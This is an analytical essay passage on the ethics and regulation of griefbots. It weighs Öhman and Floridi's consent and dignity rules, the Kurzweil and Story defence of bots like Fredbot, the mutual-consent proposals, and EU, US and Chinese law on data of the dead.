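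Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos include Yu Jialin's story in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (2026). They think research on griefbots needs to pay more attention to the mourner's inner life. By contrast, Öhman argued in his doctoral thesis, *The post-mortal condition* (2020), that the presence of the dead concerns all of society, not just the bereaved.

Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos drew on press reports about ten griefbot users and interviewed 15 potential users, whom they asked to imagine using a griefbot in 2040. Taking a psychoanalytic approach, they argue that mourners are usually drawn in by a fragment that carries the relationship, such as a voice or a pet name, rather than by a complete likeness. They call this fragment a part-object.

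Mourners respond to griefbots in different ways. Eugenia Kuyda said that talking to the Roman Mazurenko bot helped her answer questions about who he had been. Seakoo Wu, who had lost his son, hoped the technology would one day abolish the loss of loved ones. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos regard Kuyda as mourning and Wu as avoiding mourning, and conclude that griefbots are neither good nor bad in themselves. They use these cases to illustrate a theory rather than test it, and a few quotations in the press are weak evidence of how a father is grieving.

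Their interviews raise a difficulty for the view that a more accurate simulation shows more respect for the dead. One man, Juan, said he would want a cartoonish avatar because it would remind him that it wasn't really the person. The cartoon would be a poor likeness, and possibly undignified, but it might serve Juan better than a convincing copy.

Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos largely agree with Öhman about profit, and one of their examples supports his argument. When the journalist Liz Jones talked to a simulation of her mother, the bot began to say "I'm going soon" as her paid messages ran out. She said she felt more grief afterwards. The limit may partly reflect the cost of running the software, but the service still made the simulated mother talk as if she were dying again because a customer's credit was low, which is closer to putting a Santa hat on Ötzi than a flattering portrait would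 be.

### AI as the past made able to speak

Öhman's recent papers take the idea of data as remains much further. *We Are Building Gods* (2024) compares AI to gods, using an anthropological definition of a god as the personified authority of a group through time. Some early anthropologists thought that gods began as ancestors who lost their separate identities over time and merged into a single figure. A language model similarly combines the traces of countless people into one voice, which its users mistake for something outside humanity. Öhman fears a "tyranny of the past", in which the living hand over their decisions to this voice.

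*Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025) argues that data is what remains of the past, because it consists of traces left by events. Training refines those traces, much as a refinery turns long-dead organisms into fuel that moves a car. The trained model can answer questions, which gives the past a limited power to act. Öhman therefore disagrees with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls AI a mirror of the past. He prefers to call it a window, and compares it to a telephone, because when you call your mother you hear her voice and not the phone's imitation of her.

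He compares data to a corpse here too, but concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how a corpse, which exists now, can also be something past. He leaves this question to the philosophy of time. The same problem affects step 2 of the dignity argument, which depends on the remains still being, in some sense, the person.

Neither the 2025 paper nor the abstract of the 2024 paper mentions griefbots, though the 2025 paper refers in passing to chatbots that impersonate historical figures. What follows is therefore an inference from Öhman's argument, not something he has said.

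A griefbot that runs on a language model mixes one person's traces with the writing of a great many others, which Medical Xpress' *AI immortality* (2024) calls a "large collection of human-generated information". Far more of the text comes from the others. Öhman estimates from leaked figures that one person would need almost 100,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-4. Reading 10,000 text messages of ten words each at the same speed would take less than seven hours.

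Öhman says that a model consists of its data as a pancake does of eggs, milk and flour. By that standard, a griefbot of somebody's grandmother consists mostly of other people's data. Her messages may be her informational corpse, but the bot fits that description poorly. A company that presents strangers' phrases as hers arguably changes her identity more than one that makes the bot a little more cheerful than she was.

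Many of those strangers are dead too, and a company is selling a product made from their remains to a family who never knew them. If using remains in this way violates dignity, then so does almost every commercial language model, whether or not it imitates anyone. Öhman might accept that conclusion, but someone who finds it absurd has a reason to doubt the claim in step 1 that every trace a person leaves is part of that person.

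## Consent and the rules Öhman proposes

Someone who doubts that griefbots can wrong the dead might still want rules for the companies that sell them. Öhman and Floridi suggested some, using museums as their model, in *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry* (2018).

Archaeological and medical museums hold and display human remains that have no obvious owner. They are also moving their collections online, so a curator may already have to decide how to show a dead person on a website. Unlike griefbot companies, museums already had rules for displaying the dead.

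Those rules are in the International Council of Museums' code of ethics. As Öhman and Floridi describe it, the code requires museums to handle human remains in keeping with their "human dignity", which rules out treating them solely as a source of profit. Museums may sell replicas of what they exhibit, but "all aspects of the commercial venture" must respect the original. Dignity suited Öhman and Floridi because it protects people who can't know what is happening to them. It also protects groups, and has helped peoples such as the First Nations get remains back from museums.

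Under similar rules, a company would have obligations to the dead even if it were the only legal owner of their data, and regardless of what the next of kin wanted. For example, it would have to prevent hate speech and could not exploit memorial profiles commercially.

The museum comparison is loose. A griefbot is more like a replica than a corpse, since the messages it draws on survive unchanged, and the museum code of ethics allows museums to sell replicas. Overriding the next of kin also fits badly with how museums handle the return of remains, because they defer to living people who speak for the dead.

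Öhman and Floridi thought regulators could impose such rules, firms could agree on them as museums had, or a single firm could adopt them as its own policy. In 2018, hardly any regulators or firms had done so.

A supplier can impose rules too. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) recount in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* that OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 in 2021 for breaking its safety guidelines. Project December had to suspend its service. OpenAI could act faster than any regulator, but its control ended when Project December came back with its own technology. By 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed a chatbot to simulate a real person, other than a historical public figure, only with that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated".

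### Three requirements, applied to three bots

Öhman and Floridi wanted firms to guarantee at least the following:

1. **Notice.** The firm tells customers how it may display their data after they die.
2. **Consistency.** The firm does not depict people radically differently from the bot they signed up for.
3. **Own data only.** Customers upload only data that belongs to them personally, so nobody makes a bot of a dead relative or friend.

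The consistency rule exists because companies keep updating their software. Öhman and Floridi expected that a bot would probably become far more sophisticated and more "commercially calibrated" within five years of the person's death. They did not say how much change counts as radical. It is also unclear whether the rule would forbid an update that made a bot more like the person.

The three rules give very different results for Project December, HereAfter AI and Fredbot, the chatbot that Ray Kurzweil made from his father's writings.

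| | Notice | Consistency | Own data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project December, when a mourner builds the bot | Fails, because the dead person was never a customer | No original bot to compare | Fails |
| HereAfter AI, standard service | Passes if the company explains who will hear the recordings, and how | Passes while the app only replays recordings | Passes |
| Fredbot | Fails, because Fredric Kurzweil died in 1970 | No original bot to compare | Fails |

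HereAfter does well on consent because the person it represents takes part. Longreads describes how the journalist Charlotte Jee tried the company's software on her living parents. The service needs hours of conversation with its subjects, so they probably know what it is for. But a custom version built from somebody else's recordings would break the own-data rule if the speaker had already died, even though every word in it would be genuine.

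Under these rules, Joshua Barbeau could not have built his "Jessica" bot, the use that made Project December famous, because the messages and the personality were the real Jessica's. A living customer could still make a bot of himself.

Fredric Kurzweil was a pianist and conductor who escaped from Vienna after the Nazis arrived in 1938. He took almost nothing with him, and in America he saved everything, including letters, lecture notes and concert programmes. His son, Ray Kurzweil, kept the papers in a storage unit for about 50 years. Ray said that using the bot, Fredbot, felt "like talking to him", and Ray's daughter Amy, who was born after Fredric died, could stage a conversation with a grandfather she had never met. The own-data rule makes no exception for bots that comfort relatives. Öhman's rules are for firms, so they do not cover Fredbot, which a family made, but a company could not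 offer the same thing to its customers.

The rule does have advantages. A company can apply it without judging whether a bot is respectful, and it protects people who would have hated being simulated but never thought to say so.

The own-data rule doesn't follow from the museum code. Ötzi never agreed to be in a museum, and nor did most of the people whose remains museums display. The code allows this and regulates how museums treat the remains. If museums had to follow the own-data rule, they would have to take many of these remains off display. Öhman and Floridi could reply that people alive today can be asked for consent, while Ötzi can't. But that would only justify asking from now on, not forbidding everyone from making a bot of a man who died in 1970.

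The wording is also odd for writers who insist that data is part of a person and not a possession. A rule about data that "belongs" to someone assumes the data has an owner, and a text message has two plausible owners. Anyone who uploads their own WhatsApp history to make a bot of themselves also uploads their friends' messages.

### In defence of bots like Fredbot

Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story defend such bots in *Chatbots of the dead*. They argue that critics and many users wrongly assume a griefbot should stand in for the dead person and be as realistic as possible. They would rather treat it as a prop, the philosopher Kendall Walton's term for an object that guides what people imagine. A letter can be a prop. When Amy reads one from 1967 in which her grandmother mentions a ten-cent raise, she pictures her grandfather reading it.

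On this view, a griefbot is like an improvising actor who has studied a character. Nobody mistakes an Elvis impersonator for Elvis, or thinks there is only one faithful way to play him. The family decides which papers to include and which side of the person to show, and Kurzweil and Story think making these choices may be more valuable than the finished bot. In one design they imagine, the bot occasionally breaks character to ask the mourner how well it matches their memories.

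This is a good answer to the worry that griefbots delude people, but a weaker one to Öhman. Kurzweil and Story reply that the liberties AI takes with the dead are "ours to authorise", where "ours" means the living. Öhman and Floridi's own-data rule gives that authority only to the person being simulated. Fredric Kurzweil's habit of saving papers suggests that he wanted somebody to read them, but we can't infer from it what he would have thought of a chatbot.

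The theatre comparison suggests a better reply, which they don't make. Biographers and playwrights do not need permission from the dead, and few people think they should. If a play about Fredric Kurzweil would not wrong him, it is hard to see how a bot that quotes his letters would. This reply would not cover a generative bot, which also invents sentences.

They also suggest that a therapist might use a bot of an abusive parent at their angriest to help the adult child work through what happened. This example is awkward for the own-data rule, under which the child would have needed the abuser's cooperation.

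Kurzweil and Story agree with Öhman about much of the economics. They warn against companies that charge a fee to unlock a bot's "caring" traits, and they distrust ready-made bots generally. They propose giving people tools to build their own bots without much technical skill. That would suit an artist with a storage unit full of papers, but a widow who wants to hear from her husband right away will probably buy a ready-made bot.

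### Protecting the person who talks to the bot

All three of Öhman and Floridi's requirements protect the person being simulated. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, two AI ethicists at Cambridge, also consider the person who holds the dead person's messages and the person meant to talk to the bot, since these may be different people. They invented three companies to show what could go wrong.

The app *MaNana* makes bots that imitate dead grandmothers. Bianca, 35, can't afford the 50 euros a month, so she chooses the free version, which puts advertisements into the conversation. The bot copies her grandmother Laura's accent and even her typing errors. One evening, while Bianca is making carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order some from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the bot.

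*Paren't* is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, spends months preparing a bot for her eight-year-old son Sam and corrects its answers herself. After her death, the bot objects when Sam speaks of her in the past tense and later describes meeting him in person.

*Stay* lets people leave a bot to their families. Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly makes one for his adult children and pays for 20 years of service. His son Simon ignores the invitation and keeps getting reminders, some of them written by the bot. His daughter Rebecca uses it, finds it exhausting and asks the company to turn it off. The company refuses because its contract was with Henry.

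These stories are not evidence of how often such things happen, but they are useful tests of Öhman and Floridi's requirements, which do poorly on them. The own-data rule would prevent what happens in *MaNana*. But the bot in *Stay* could satisfy all three requirements and still do the same harm, because Henry knew what he was buying, used his own data, and got the bot he signed up for. *Paren't* could also satisfy the notice and own-data rules. The consistency rule might prohibit the promise to meet Sam, if that counts as a radical change in Anna, but it would do so for her sake and not for his.

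Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose a principle of mutual consent. The dead person should have agreed to the bot, and the company should get explicit agreement from the people meant to use it before contacting them. The company should also make it easy to stop using the bot. Bots should be kept off social media, where a relative might come across one by accident, and children should not have access to them. The company should warn adults about the risks before they start.

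*The Making of Digital Ghosts* also adopts mutual consent and gives a commercial reason for it. It describes a hypothetical company that builds a man's avatar without asking anyone and then offers it to his grandchildren for $9.99 a month, much as amusement parks photograph people on a ride and sell them the picture at the exit.

Companies would also need a way to retire a bot, at the request of the person who supplied the data or after a long period without use. Hollanek suggested to the University of Cambridge that this might involve a digital funeral. That might have helped Bianca, whose problem was partly that she had no decent way to end things. Öhman and Floridi's requirements cover how a bot is created and changed, but not how it is retired.

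The two pairs disagree most about bots of people who never consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call a ban unfeasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They propose that the service instead ask customers questions as they build the bot, such as whether the dead person ever told them how they wanted to be remembered.

Verification is less of an obstacle than this suggests. A company can ask the person to make the recordings in its app, as HereAfter normally does, and refuse uploads about anyone else. Some people would cheat, but people also cheat age limits, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska support. A better objection is that the ban would take something valuable from mourners whose relatives would not have minded. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's own alternative looks weak, since a customer who badly wants the bot can click through the questions.

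### What the law required in late 2026

Öhman and Floridi presented their approach as consistent with European law, because the EU calls people "data subjects" and its data protection law, the GDPR, makes dignity central. But the European Union's *Recital 27 Not Applicable to Data of Deceased Persons* (2016), part of the GDPR's preamble, states that the regulation "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons". Recitals are not binding in themselves, but regulators use them to interpret the law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same position in *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?*, and tells the public that it cannot pursue complaints about a dead person's data.

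The GDPR still requires a company to tell customers, while they are alive, what it will use their data for. It also protects the mourner, so it covers whatever a grandson tells a griefbot, but it doesn't cover the messages from his dead grandmother that the bot was built from.

Recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for the dead, and Denmark has done so. Its Data Protection Act extends the GDPR to a person's data for ten years after death. During that time, a griefbot company would need a legal basis for using the messages. The GDPR accepts bases other than consent, so the Danish law requires less than the own-data rule. In 2025 the Danish government also proposed a right against realistic digital imitations of a person, lasting until 50 years after death. The proposal covered making imitations available to the public, so it probably would not apply to a bot that one daughter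 uses in private.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) state that the Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (2026). They must also mark generated text, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. The marking duty began on 2 December for systems already on the market in August, as McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026) explains.

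None of this meets Öhman and Floridi's notice rule, which is about telling people what will happen to them after they die. The AI Act requires telling the mourner something she almost certainly knows already. It also does little about invented memories, since marking everything the bot produces would not distinguish what her mother really said from what the model made up.

The Act also has a rule on labelling deep fakes, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes as images, audio or video that resemble an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. That leaves out griefbots that only produce text. A cloned voice might be covered, but it isn't obvious that someone who has died is an "existing person".

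American state laws mostly protect the famous. A 2024 California law, AB 1836, lets the heirs of a "deceased personality" sue over an unauthorised digital replica in an audiovisual work or sound recording, but only if the dead person's voice or likeness had commercial value. New York's rules on digital replicas of the dead protect performers. Jessica Pereira was neither famous nor a performer, and the bot that simulated her only wrote text. Where the California law applies, it comes close to the own-data rule for strangers, but the family can still give permission.

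China goes further in protecting ordinary people. Article 994 of its Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children or parents take action against anyone who harms that person's name, likeness, reputation, privacy or remains. This list suits Öhman's position well because it protects a person's privacy along with their corpse. The law could help families like that of the singer Qiao Renliang. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, his parents were outraged when fans made an AI avatar of him without their consent.

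Chinese law relies on relatives to defend the dead, but relatives make many of the bots. Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives copy a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. Yu Jialin, who built a bot of his grandfather, would count as a close relative, so the law may have helped him get the material for a bot that Öhman and Floridi's own-data rule would have stopped him from making.

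None of these laws contains the consistency rule, and none forbids a family to make a griefbot for itself.

### The World Heritage proposal

Öhman's later proposals are mostly about archives. In *The Ethics of Our Digital Afterlives*, his 2023 talk at The Conference in Malmö, he called the data of the dead "the heritage of the 21st century" and questioned whether one or two companies should control access to it. He also asked whether people can influence which version of them others see after they die, a question close to his earlier worry about griefbots.

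Öhman wants new institutions to share power over large archives of personal data, and a possible model is UNESCO's World Heritage system. In Uppsala University's *Researcher wants to see shared power over data of deceased*, he points out that the pyramids stand on Egyptian territory, but Egypt must still follow certain rules and may not rebuild or destroy them. Several kinds of expert would help decide what data to keep, as they do when a museum thins out its collection. His main example is the #MeToo movement, much of which took place on Twitter. Elon Musk, who bought the company, can now decide which researchers see that record.

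In a 2025 interview (Intelligence Squared, 2026), Öhman said he did not want a state or a UN body to take over the archives. He compared them to the records of the Second World War, which are spread over thousands of museums and collections, so nobody controls the whole story. He welcomed tools that give individuals power over their own data, but said they come too late for the hundreds of millions of internet users who have already died.

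He also called for new laws to give the dead some basic protection, with rights comparable but not identical to those the living have under the GDPR. He thought it "crazy" that the buyers of a bankrupt company can do whatever they like with its dead customers' data, and he attributed the lack of protection to the dead not having "very strong lobbying groups in Brussels".

Rules like these could affect griefbots, although he was not talking about them. They might stop a griefbot company from buying the profiles of dead users when a social network failed, or protect the recordings held by a service such as HereAfter if it closed. They would not affect a mourner who copies old messages from her own phone, which is how many griefbots begin.

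The rules for the pyramids would be stricter if applied literally. The ban on rebuilding seems to prohibit re-creation services, and the ban on destruction might keep a family from deleting a dead man's messages, although the family could still retire a bot based on them.

The World Heritage idea also puts less weight on individual consent than the 2018 requirements did. Öhman told Intelligence Squared that studying the past is an ethical imperative, and that earlier generations should allow research on their digital footprints. He acknowledged that this can conflict with the privacy of the dead. Öhman can consistently allow this research and oppose griefbots, because a griefbot invents statements for a dead woman and a historian reading her messages does not. But her lack of consent can no longer be his only objection to the griefbot, because she didn't consent to the historian's research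 either.
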